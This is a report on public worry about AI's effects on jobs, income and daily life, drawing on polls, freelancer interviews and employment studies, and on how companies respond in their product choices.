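# Public worry about AI's effect on jobs, income and daily life, and how companies' product choices respond

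## The worries, and the choices open to a company

Artificial intelligence (AI) now writes text, draws pictures, answers customers' questions and produces computer code. Many people who use it expect it to eliminate jobs and make daily life worse. Companies that sell to the public face this worry when they put AI into a product or use it in place of staff. In 2025, Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, drew widespread criticism online after its chief executive declared the company "AI-first". Some companies respond by changing the product, some change only what they say about it, and some wait. Their reasons are hard to establish, because a company that drops an AI feature after a protest may also have found that the feature worked badly, cost too much or broke a law.

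### Three kinds of worry

People who tell pollsters that AI worries them can mean different things. They may fear displacement, which is losing paid work to a machine or program. They may expect to keep working but earn less, because of lower wages, fewer hours or less bargaining power. Or they may dislike how AI is changing their daily lives.

Freelancers can face displacement and falling pay at once. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh in mid-2025. A graphic designer said that a logo used to take three to five days, that AI now makes one in fifteen minutes at most, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. A woman who does search optimisation and social media marketing still had clients, but they might offer her less, and when she asked why, they answered, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients could push her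 price down just by mentioning AI, without using it. Another freelancer recalled an unwritten rule in his circle against designing a logo for less than five dollars. People now do it for one, two or three, though he blamed inexperienced newcomers for that before he blamed AI. Only three of the 30 directly described pressure on prices, so the interviews show how it can happen but not how common it is.

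People can dislike how AI changes their daily lives whether or not they have a job. A pensioner may resent having to deal with a chatbot when they phone the bank, with no way to reach a person. Other people mind a search page that opens with a machine-written summary, or a writing assistant that keeps offering help. It is useful to separate these complaints from those about work, because a remedy for one often doesn't help with the other. For example, a setting that turns off AI features in a web browser doesn't help an illustrator who has stopped getting commissions.

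### Worry about oneself, worry about everyone, and what people do

Societal worry is concern about what AI will do to the country or to people in general, such as the fear that it will mean fewer American jobs. Personal worry is concern about one's own job, income or life, such as a worker's fear that AI will take her job. *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports both kinds. About 10% of the workers surveyed in December 2025 feared for their own job, while 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer workers in their own industry.

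Similarly, sixteen of the Bangladeshi freelancers told Hasan that AI was replacing freelance work, but eleven of those sixteen saw the loss as falling elsewhere, on beginners, simple tasks or some other trade. They may have been right about their own prospects. Either way, a company that hears "AI will destroy jobs" from a customer can't tell from that statement alone whether the customer feels threatened.

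What customers say also doesn't settle what they will do. A stated preference is what people say in a survey or experiment that they want or would buy, as when a subscriber ticks a box saying she would rather have lessons written by people. Observed behaviour is what people do, measured by use, purchases, cancellations or retention, as when the same subscriber renews for another year. Her renewal doesn't prove that she didn't mean her answer, since people also act under pressure.

 

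Thirteen of the 30 freelancers used AI in their work and also said it was replacing freelance work. Hasan calls this an "adoption bind", in which each worker uses the tool to stay competitive while other people's use of it lowers the value of the work. Their use of AI is therefore poor evidence that they welcome it.

### Earlier fears of automation

**The Luddites.** Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in organised raids. In Nottingham, where the riots began, workers cared more about low wages and work practices than about machinery itself, according to *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015). The wool-croppers of Yorkshire, however, clearly did want to slow mechanisation.

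The mass unemployment that people feared did not follow. But after 1815 factories quickly wiped out the handloom weavers and frame knitters, and the real incomes of most home workers and independent artisans fell while factory wages rose. Mokyr and colleagues describe the transition as largely limited to one generation, though that was a long time for the people who lived through it. The fears about income and a vanishing way of life came true for many of them.

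US unemployment crept up from about 3% after the Korean War, and some people blamed automation. The boldest of them expected machines to eliminate all but a few jobs. In 1964, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to investigate. The commission concluded in its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, that "technology eliminates jobs, not work."

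It argued, in part, that unemployment falls only when output grows faster than the combined growth of the labour force and output per hour, minus any decline in hours worked. Output growth had slowed from 5.2% a year in 1947–53 to 2.4% in 1953–60, just as the labour force began to grow faster. After 1960 output growth averaged slightly more than 4.5%, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. The commissioners blamed weak demand for the general level of unemployment, but they accepted that technology partly determined which workers and towns were hit. Coal mining, for example, had lost 46% of its jobs in seven years.

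Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on nine traits of those occupations, including manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for each of 702 occupations. They counted a probability above 0.7 as high risk.

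Many readers took the figure as a forecast of job losses. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, replied that it "wasn't even a prediction", only an estimate of what technology could in principle do. That is partly fair, but in 2013 they had suggested "perhaps a decade or two" and written that the probability scale could serve as a rough timeline, so readers had some reason to read it as a forecast. Other researchers who started from the same method put the share of jobs at risk at 9% and 14%.

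The losses have so far been much smaller than the alarming reading implied. *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (Handel, 2026) found little evidence of mass displacement in US data for 2010–2023. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) followed 70 of the occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones. Results varied widely within the high-risk group, where employment fell by 51% for telemarketers and rose by 131% for models. The pandemic also occurred during this period and may have affected the figures.

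*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) gives the usual explanation for why automation has not wiped out most work. Machines replace some labour, but they also make other labour more productive and raise output, which increases the demand for workers. This is a decent answer to worries about society as a whole, but a much weaker one for a worker whose own job may be automated, such as a telemarketer.

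### What a company can do

A company facing such worries has roughly seven choices. The benefits and drawbacks below follow from what each choice involves, and their size depends on the case.

| Response | What it costs the company | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Nothing at first; perhaps customers and goodwill later | Keeps whatever AI saves or earns, and may suffice if the anger passes |
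| Change only the message | Little, unless the product later contradicts the words | Clears up a misunderstanding; leaves jobs, pay and the product as they were |
| Make the feature optional | Work on settings and on a version without AI; probably less use of the feature | Gives users control over their own day |
| Disclose the AI | Record-keeping, arguments over what counts, possibly lost sales | Lets buyers decide for themselves |
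| Guarantee a human alternative | Wages for as long as the guarantee lasts | Gives customers a way past the machine and preserves some paid work |
| Promise not to use AI | The savings AI would have brought, and the effort of checking suppliers | Appeals to buyers who object to AI and can keep work with people |
| Withdraw | The money already spent, and the users who liked the feature | Removes the thing people objected to |

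An optional feature can be opt-in or opt-out. The default, meaning the setting that applies if the user does nothing, is off for an opt-in feature and on for an opt-out feature. Both give the user a choice, but an opt-out feature also reaches everyone who never opens the settings menu. A company that counts those people as users will report wide adoption, even though some of them may not know the feature is there.

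An AI disclosure is a statement to the buyer or user that AI made, or is part of, a product. It doesn't change how the company made the product. A human-made claim is a public promise that people, not AI, made or will provide something. The promise is reliable only if the company knows its own supply chain, since a freelancer or an agency may use AI without mentioning it.

The choices also address different worries. An off switch or a label mainly addresses worries about daily life and the buyer's conscience. Keeping human staff or promising human work can protect jobs, but neither guarantees what those jobs pay. Even withdrawing an AI feature may do nothing for displaced workers if the company does not hire them back.

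### Why companies hear worry poorly

The most noticeable evidence a company gets of how people feel is often a backlash, a burst of public criticism of one of its decisions. The people who post angry comments are a self-selected group that includes devoted customers, people who cancelled years ago, and people who have never bought anything from the company.

Suppose an app has ten million paying customers. Twenty thousand furious posts would overwhelm its social media staff but would come from at most 0.2% of those customers. If 1% of customers cancelled without complaining, the app would lose 100,000 of them, and its records might show little more than the dates they left. An exit questionnaire helps only if people fill it in, and someone who ticks "too expensive" may mean that the product is no longer worth the money since AI was added. The company has no record of people who decided never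 to sign up.

A company can therefore overrate a loud protest or fail to notice customers who leave without complaining. Critics who don't resemble its customers may still be right. A translator who has lost contracts knows something about displacement that a satisfied subscriber doesn't, even if the translator has never used the app.

### Telling a response to worry from something else

Four questions help establish whether public worry led a company to change a product: what changed, when it changed, what reason the company gave, and what else could explain the change.

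The change in the product comes first because a chief executive can express regret while every setting, contract and staffing plan stays the same. Dates can rule out some explanations, since a change that a company scheduled before a protest began can hardly be a reaction to it. But close timing doesn't prove that an outcry caused a change. A company might withdraw a product two days after an outcry mainly because of a fault that the outcry exposed. The company's stated reason is also evidence, but companies have an interest in sounding attentive, or in blaming a technical problem when the idea itself was at fault.

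The hardest part is ruling out other explanations, and labour economists have the same difficulty with the job losses themselves. Using US payroll records up to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. AI is an obvious possible cause, but Iscenko and Millet, whose work is cited in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better.

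Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for exposure to rate increases. They concede that the gap shrinks once they account for education, and they do not claim to have settled the cause. The rival explanations for a company's decision are usually poor quality, privacy, cost or law. Several can be true at once, and if the public record doesn't show which ones applied, the motive is unknown.

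## What polls find about jobs and income

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs, and that majority grew in 2026. Far fewer American workers worry about losing their own job to technology, though that share also grew. Pollsters seldom ask what people think AI will do to their pay, so worry about income is harder to measure than worry about job loss.

### Jobs in the country

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June for its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). It asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years, with "not sure" as a fourth option. The share expecting fewer jobs was 71%, up from 64% in August 2024, and only 5% expected more. The margin of error is 1.8 percentage points, so the rise is too large to attribute to chance.

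Views changed most among young adults. The share of people under 30 who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, McClain and Park report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Adults under 30 are now as pessimistic as those aged 30 to 64, while Americans aged 65 and over are the least pessimistic, at 63%.

Other pollsters found the same trend. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked US adults whether advances in AI were likely to decrease job opportunities, increase them or make little difference. The share expecting a decrease rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup reports from its polling with Bentley University that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. Semafor reports that 6% expected an increase.

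More people expect job losses within ten years than within twenty, which looks odd. Much of the difference may come from Pew's "not sure" option, which 14% of people chose. Among those who gave one of the other three answers, 83% expected fewer jobs.

People who expect AI to reduce jobs may still expect it to strengthen the economy. CivicScience, a polling company, surveyed more than 7,300 US adults online in October 2026 for a new index of feeling about AI. The index scores each topic as the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. Faster economic growth scored +10 and job creation scored −30.4. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes this as a gap between what people think AI will do collectively and what it will do to individuals. That isn't quite right, because job creation also concerns the whole country. The scores fit a simpler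 reading, in which many people expect companies to produce more without employing more people.

### People's own jobs

In August 2026, 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 adults for the poll, 507 of whom had a job. If the 2025 sample was similarly small, chance alone could produce a difference of five points or slightly more, so worry has probably risen, but by how much is uncertain.

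Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency, gives more figures from this poll. In 2017, only 13% worried about losing their jobs because of technology. In 2026, this worry was more common among those aged 18 to 44 (34%) than among those 45 and over (19%).

Quinnipiac University asks employed adults how concerned they are that AI specifically may make their job obsolete. In March 2026, 30% were very or somewhat concerned, up from 21% in April 2025. Two pollsters using different wording found increases of seven and nine points over roughly the same period, which makes it less likely that either is a fluke.

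Job insecurity in general, however, hardly changed. SSRS, a US research company, surveys about 1,030 people at a time. In its *Economic Attitudes Survey Wave 6 Topline* (2026), 37% were very or moderately worried about their job stability in June 2026, compared with 36% in March 2025. One possible explanation is that some people who already felt insecure now blame technology, but this is a guess because SSRS and Gallup surveyed different people.

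People also worry about the jobs of those they live with. In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 US adults that ended on 8 June 2026, 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that the share was 61% among Democrats and 47% among Republicans, and varied little by age, gender or education. Because the question covers the whole household, it can capture the worries of people such as a retired woman who lives with her programmer son. Polls that ask only workers about their own jobs leave these people out.

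The parties are further apart on AI risks as a whole. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people. Gallup surveyed US workers four times between 2023 and early 2026. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis (2026) compared those who used AI at least several times a week with those who used it a few times a month or year. The frequent users were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years. He concludes that AI use raises anxiety, except where managers follow well-structured practices. Another possible explanation is that frequent users tend to have jobs that AI can do more of, so they would have more to fear even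 if they didn't use it. Either way, companies can't assume that customers who use AI often are less worried.

### Why 71% and 27% do not conflict

Pew's 71% and Gallup's 27% can both be accurate. If AI eliminated one in ten US jobs over the next 20 years and nothing replaced them, everyone who told Pew they expected fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers would be right to expect to keep theirs.

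The two questions differ in who answered, whose job they concern, the time span and whether they name "AI" or "technology" as the threat. Two more polls help separate these differences. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) includes a survey, conducted from 16 to 22 April, of 2,000 people in the UK, 1,215 of them workers. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), commissioned by a progressive advocacy group, covers 1,533 Americans aged 18 to 75 who had or wanted work, interviewed from 11 to 16 June.

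| Poll | Who answered | Whose job | Time span | Threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | The country's | 20 years | AI | 71% expect fewer jobs |
| Gallup | US workers | Their own | Near future | Technology | 27% worry it will become obsolete |
| Quinnipiac University | US adults | People's in general | None given | AI | 70% expect fewer opportunities |
| Quinnipiac University | US workers | Their own | None given | AI | 30% are concerned it may become obsolete |
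| King's College London | UK workers | The economy's | None given | AI | 69% worry about the economic impact of job losses |
| King's College London | UK workers | Their own | None given | AI | 38% worry AI will replace it |
| Ipsos | US labour force | The country's | None given | AI | 67% expect lost jobs and more pressure on workers |
| Ipsos | US workers | Their own | None given | AI | 6% say AI will replace it |

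How much worry polls find depends most on whether they ask people about their own jobs or about jobs in general. The British survey is the best evidence, because the same workers answered both questions on the same scale, from "very worried" to "not at all worried". Their worry was 31 points lower for their own job than for the economy. The gap was 40 points in the Quinnipiac University poll, but its questions also differed in other ways.

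Poll results depend much less on who answers than on what they are asked. In the UK, 57% of the public and 54% of workers agreed that AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. Gallup would probably not have got a figure near 71% by asking a different group its own question.

Gallup's use of "technology" rather than "AI" can't explain the gap either. The broader word also covers robots, self-service tills and more, so it should, if anything, increase the number of worried workers.

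Answers also depend on the time span a poll asks about. When King's College London asked the UK public about AI's effect on jobs, 32% said it was mainly replacing workers now, and 47% said it mainly would be in five years. That question was about jobs in general, but a longer span could also raise worry about people's own jobs. A question about "the near future" must miss some people who worry about later years, such as a 30-year-old accountant who feels safe until 2030 but not until 2045. She could tell Gallup that she isn't worried and tell Pew that she expects fewer jobs.

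Pew also asked what people think will happen, whereas Gallup asked what worries them. People can worry about things they consider unlikely, so Gallup's 27% doesn't measure how many workers expect to be out of work. When Ipsos asked employed Americans how AI would affect their own job, only 6% said AI would replace it. Another 34% said AI would improve the job, and 24% said AI would make it worse by making tasks harder or the work less satisfying.

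Some workers may still be too optimistic about their own jobs, but these polls can't settle that because nobody yet knows how many jobs AI will eliminate. Worry among 27% would be more than enough if AI eliminated one job in ten, but if it eliminated half, many people would lose jobs they had thought were safe.

### Pay, hours and who gains

Polls on pay and hours rarely mention AI. Since at least 2023, Gallup has asked workers whether they worry about several things happening to them "personally, in the near future". In August 2026, according to Sputnik, 33% worried that their employer would reduce their benefits, 24% that they would be laid off and 21% that their wages or hours would be cut. Gallup (2023) found similar results, with 31% worried about benefits, 20% about layoffs, 24% about wages and 19% about hours. The questions about wages and hours don't name a cause, so the answers don't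 separate worry about AI from worry about other causes.

Ipsos also asked workers how likely they were to have their pay or hours cut in the next 12 months, again without mentioning AI, and held the answers for later release. Neither pollster's questions would identify workers who keep a client but earn less because the client could mention AI, a problem some Bangladeshi freelancers described to Hasan.

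Polls provide better evidence on who people think will gain. In the Ipsos poll, 51% said AI at work would benefit only or mostly business owners and executives. Another 27% expected owners and workers to benefit equally, 6% chose workers and 14% said nobody would benefit. In the UK, 65% told King's College London that the economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while 7% said they would be shared fairly across society. The phrase "wealthy investors" may have led some people to choose that answer, but 58% of the 506 employers in a parallel survey chose it too.

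The British researchers also found that 51% of the public agreed that AI would lead to "more income inequality and a more polarised society". In an Ipsos survey of 1,085 Americans in January 2026, 55% agreed. Both numbers are hard to interpret because the statement contains two claims. Someone who expects more polarisation but no change in incomes might well agree with it.

The public has some reason to expect little extra pay from AI. Of the 396 UK employers who said AI had improved productivity, 14% had increased pay or bonuses as a result, while 41% had invested in more AI or other technology. Workers may have gained in other ways, as 27% of the employers reported shorter hours or more flexibility.

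AI use is also more common among people who are already well paid. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) reports that roughly half of US workers earning $100,000 or more use AI at least a few times a month, compared with about a quarter or fewer of those earning under $50,000. Jones (2026) found in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that workers who use AI are more likely to already hold good jobs. If using AI raises pay, better-off workers will probably benefit first.

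Many Americans worry more about household finances than about AI. In July 2026, 49% told the Pew Research Center that they were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, while more were very concerned about the cost of healthcare (69%), food and consumer goods (66%) and housing (64%). Pollsters mostly ask about AI and household finances separately, so these answers don't show whether people expect AI to make it harder to pay their own rent.

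The Ipsos and Pew results also don't show how many people support a guaranteed income. The Ipsos questionnaire has more than thirty questions about work, pay and AI, but none about whether the government should replace the wages of people who lose work to AI. Pew Research Center published no such question with its June figures on jobs. A person who expects AI to eliminate jobs might want a guaranteed income, retraining, limits on AI or nothing at all, and the job-loss figures don't show which.

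### Do people in richer countries worry more?

A common explanation for differences between countries is that people in richer ones worry more because AI can do more of their work. Data from the European Training Foundation, an EU agency, partly support this. About 60% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries. But exposure only means that AI could affect some of the tasks in a job. The agency estimates that roughly 5% of jobs are at high risk of complete automation, even in high-income countries.

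Testing the explanation would require asking the same question in rich and poor countries, but recent polls on job fears mostly compare rich countries with one another. EY (2025), a consultancy, surveyed 4,929 employees in nine European countries and found that four in ten worried that organisations would need fewer people because of AI, up six points. The European Commission's *European Business Cycle Indicators* (April 2026) includes a paper on how consumers think AI affects productivity, the quality of work and job security.

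The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026), apparently describing the same research, reports that a Commission survey of 18 member states found fear of displacement was highest among younger, lower-income and less-educated people. This counts against the idea that having more money makes people more afraid of AI. It doesn't disprove the explanation, since people in richer countries could still worry more overall even if the poorer people in each country worry most.

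Education doesn't have the same effect everywhere either. King's College London found that 45% of UK workers with higher education worried that AI would replace their job, compared with 34% of those without. In the Commission's survey, less-educated workers were more fearful, and in the US poll by Reuters and Ipsos, education made little difference. The pollsters asked different questions, which may explain some of the variation.

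The age pattern may also have changed in Europe. Euronews (2025) reported a European survey in which 71% of people aged 15 to 24 said new technologies had a positive effect on their job, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over. A year later, the Commission found more fear of job displacement among the young. But a young office worker could easily hold both views if she finds AI useful now and expects to lose her job to it later.

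Comparisons between two rich countries can mislead too. Asked whether AI would create new jobs to make up for those lost, 28% of people in the UK and 35% in the US agreed, but 24% of the British and only 12% of the Americans answered "don't know". Among those with an opinion, Americans were only slightly more hopeful, with 40% agreeing compared with 37% of the British.

The claim that people in richer countries worry more about their jobs is plausible, but these polls don't test it. National averages can also hide groups of exposed workers in poorer countries, such as the Bangladeshi freelancers Hasan interviewed.

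### Has AI reduced employment?

The best evidence that AI is already reducing the number of jobs is the 19% employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI. Payroll records are well suited to finding such a gap because they can be broken down by age and occupation.

National employment totals could easily hide job losses among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. If these workers held 2% of all jobs and a fifth of those jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by only 0.4%, and ordinary growth elsewhere could make up for that. Payroll records don't contain employers' reasons for hiring fewer people, and they leave out most freelancers.

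Some evidence on hiring is consistent with this. According to The Next Web, a Harvard study found that startups built around AI hire fewer junior staff and more senior ones. One would expect this if AI does the work companies used to give to beginners. But such startups may be unusual in other ways, and their hiring doesn't show how a bank or a supermarket will hire.

The case against a large effect so far is also strong. New claims for US unemployment benefits stayed below 200,000 for a month in autumn 2026, which has rarely happened since the 1960s (Brown and Rothschild, *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, 34% of US employees said their employer was expanding its workforce and 21% said it was shrinking (James and Pendell, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, 2026). The share reporting cuts nearly tripled between mid-2022 and the third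 quarter of 2025, then levelled off.

Unemployment benefit claims are a good measure of mass layoffs but a poor measure of jobs that companies never advertise. A firm that gives its junior work to AI can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off, and most new graduates haven't worked enough to claim benefits. Low layoffs and weak hiring are therefore consistent with AI closing off entry-level work, but also with employers just being nervous about the economy. At least one study that The Next Web mentions attributes young people's difficulties more to weak hiring in general than to AI.

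Americans have noticed the weak hiring. Brown and Rothschild cite a Pew survey of 5,062 adults from 28 September to 4 October 2026, in which 48% were very concerned that people who want to work can't find jobs, up from 27% in July 2022. People surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in September put their chance of finding a new job within three months of losing theirs at 46%. Someone can feel secure in a job and still dread having to look for another. AI may make that dread worse, whether or not it has caused the weak hiring.

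Data on individual companies tend to be more encouraging. European firms that invest heavily in AI are 4% more likely to hire than firms that don't use it, according to European Central Bank research described in The Daily Perspective's *AI Investment Linked to Job Growth, Not Layoffs, European Data Shows* (2026). Companies that use AI for research and innovation drive the growth. This is decent evidence that adopting AI doesn't usually lead a firm to shrink immediately. It is weaker evidence about total employment, because growing firms have more money to spend on AI, and a firm that uses AI may win customers from a competitor that then lays people off.

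Handel found little mass displacement in US data, which is a useful baseline, but his data end in 2023, before many companies had begun to use generative AI widely. The later figures make a large fall in total US employment unlikely so far. Young people in occupations exposed to AI do seem to be faring worse in the job market, and AI is probably one cause, though how much it contributes is disputed. None of this tests the forecast to 2046 that 71% of Americans made to Pew.

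### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

King's College London surveyed UK employers in April 2026. Of the 460 that used AI, 22% said they had made roles redundant or reduced hiring specifically because of it. The share was 9% among firms with 11 to 49 staff and 29% among those with 250 to 999.

These figures count companies, not jobs, so a firm that left one vacancy unfilled counts the same as one that dismissed 300 people. The question also combines redundancies with reduced hiring, so the share of employers that dismissed anyone could be much lower than 22%.

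Employers' explanations may be wrong or self-serving as well. Of the employers surveyed, 64% said that investors, shareholders or senior leaders were encouraging them to use AI. A manager under that pressure may credit AI for a job cut that falling sales would have forced anyway. Another may not mention AI's role in a cut, to avoid bad publicity. It isn't clear which happens more often.

"AI-related" layoffs can also mean different things. In May 2026 the software company Intuit told staff it would cut 17% of its workforce to streamline operations and focus on its main bets, including AI, Reuters reported. A company that moves money from salaries into AI projects is in one sense cutting jobs because of AI, even if AI isn't doing the work of the people who left. The distinction may not matter much to those people, but it is very important for estimating how many jobs AI can do.

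Workers' accounts have the opposite problem, since workers often don't know why they lost a job. Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey, told Reuters that she had recently lost work writing advocacy letters and suspected AI had played a part. Berkowitz cites an August survey of young Americans in which more than a quarter said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Dozens of friends of one dismissed worker could all truthfully answer yes, so the number of lost jobs behind that figure could be small.

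Of the 101 UK employers who had cut roles or hiring because of AI, 33% told King's College London that efficiency had improved without significant downsides. Another 32% said efficiency had improved but the cuts had also caused problems, such as skills gaps or low morale. A further 12% said the cuts had created more problems than they solved.

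## What polls find about daily life

Americans worry about AI for many reasons besides jobs. In June 2026, 52% told Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Even so, about half of adults use AI chatbots, a much larger share than two years earlier.

### More concerned than excited

Pew has asked Americans this question every year since 2021, and respondents can also say they feel both equally. The table shows McClain and Park's figures for the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

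| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. The overall figure has hardly changed since, but concern has changed within age groups. Most of the rise among people over 30 came by 2023. Since then, concern has fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64 and risen by 13 among those under 30. The youngest adults used to be much less concerned than the oldest, and now they are nearly as concerned.

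The 2021 figure isn't perfectly comparable with the latest one because in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, as Roser notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). This difference is unlikely to explain why young people's concern kept rising after 2024.

Roser compared five surveys with different questions and found more negative than positive views in all of them. But the number of optimists depends heavily on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. Gallup offered one in 2026, and 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while 9% said more good. When Quinnipiac University asked about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives without offering a middle answer, 34% said more good than harm and 55% said more harm (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Many people who choose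 the middle answer can probably see some good in AI, so the 9% understates how many might welcome a useful product.

### What people fear

In June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 adults and asked those who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. They most often mentioned weaker human skills and connections (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). Of all the adults surveyed, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% expected it to make them better. Half expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to make them better. Views on problem-solving were less negative, with 38% expecting AI to make people worse at it and 29% expecting it to make them better.

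Americans have similar worries about medicine, where about half expect AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). People might still want a human involved even if AI were more accurate. When Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. One of the university's computer scientists took this as a sign of distrust, but it also means that 84% would accept AI's involvement.

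Fear about personal data is even more common. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% more secure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). This fear seems to keep some people from using chatbots. Among those who don't use them, 54% said concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason they don't (Pew Research Center, 2026).

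People also worry about whether they can trust what they see and read. In the 2025 survey, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. In March 2026, 28% told Quinnipiac University that they had shared a video and later found out that AI had generated it. The true share is probably higher, since some people never find out. In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

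Americans' views of AI's effect on education have worsened quickly. Quinnipiac University found that the share who think AI will do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. Pew's October 2026 survey of 5,273 adults also found sharp rises in the share who expect AI to harm schools and the share who expect it to harm the environment. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) attributes both increases mainly to young adults.

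In a 2025 poll, 41% of Americans were already very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel, according to AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment*. These figures measure concern, which may have little to do with how much each industry pollutes.

Finally, 57% of respondents told Pew in 2025 that they had little or no control over whether AI was part of their lives, and 61% wanted more control, up from 55% a year earlier. Wanting this personal control is different from wanting humanity to stay in charge of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. A company can give people some of the personal control they want by adding a setting, but this doesn't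 help keep humanity in charge of AI.

### Costs that reach households

Some people expect AI to make life more expensive, whether or not they use it. In March 2026, 65% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Of those, 72% said electricity costs were a reason, 64% said water use and 41% said noise. So just under half of all adults oppose a local data centre at least partly because of electricity costs. Fewer might have cited these costs if the pollster hadn't suggested them. But McClain and Park cite Pew findings that more Americans think data centres have a bad effect on home energy costs than a good one.

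Neither poll measured electricity bills. A data centre can raise bills if the grid needs new lines and power stations and the utility spreads the cost over all its customers. It can also lower them if it pays a good share of the grid's fixed costs. Fuel prices and storm repairs also change bills, so measuring AI's effect would require comparing similar areas with and without data centres.

AI can also make phones and computers more expensive, because data centres compete with device manufacturers for memory chips. Shoppers see the higher price but not its cause, so it is probably less likely to make them angry at AI than a data centre near their home.

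### More use without more approval

In Pew surveys, 33% of US adults said in August 2024 that they had used an AI chatbot, and 49% said in February 2026 that they used one. The real increase may be larger than 16 points because Pew changed the question. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, while in 2026 it asked everyone whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have said yes in 2024 but might say no in 2026.

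Americans haven't come to like AI more as their use of it has grown a lot, but how much their views have worsened depends on the poll. Pew's main measure of concern barely moved over the same period. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had already been 40% in 2023. Quinnipiac University's polls show the clearest worsening. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55% in a year, while the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%.

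### Are users and critics different people?

In Pew's polling, 49% of people use chatbots and 52% are more concerned than excited about AI. These could be almost entirely different people, with about half the country using AI and the other half disliking it.

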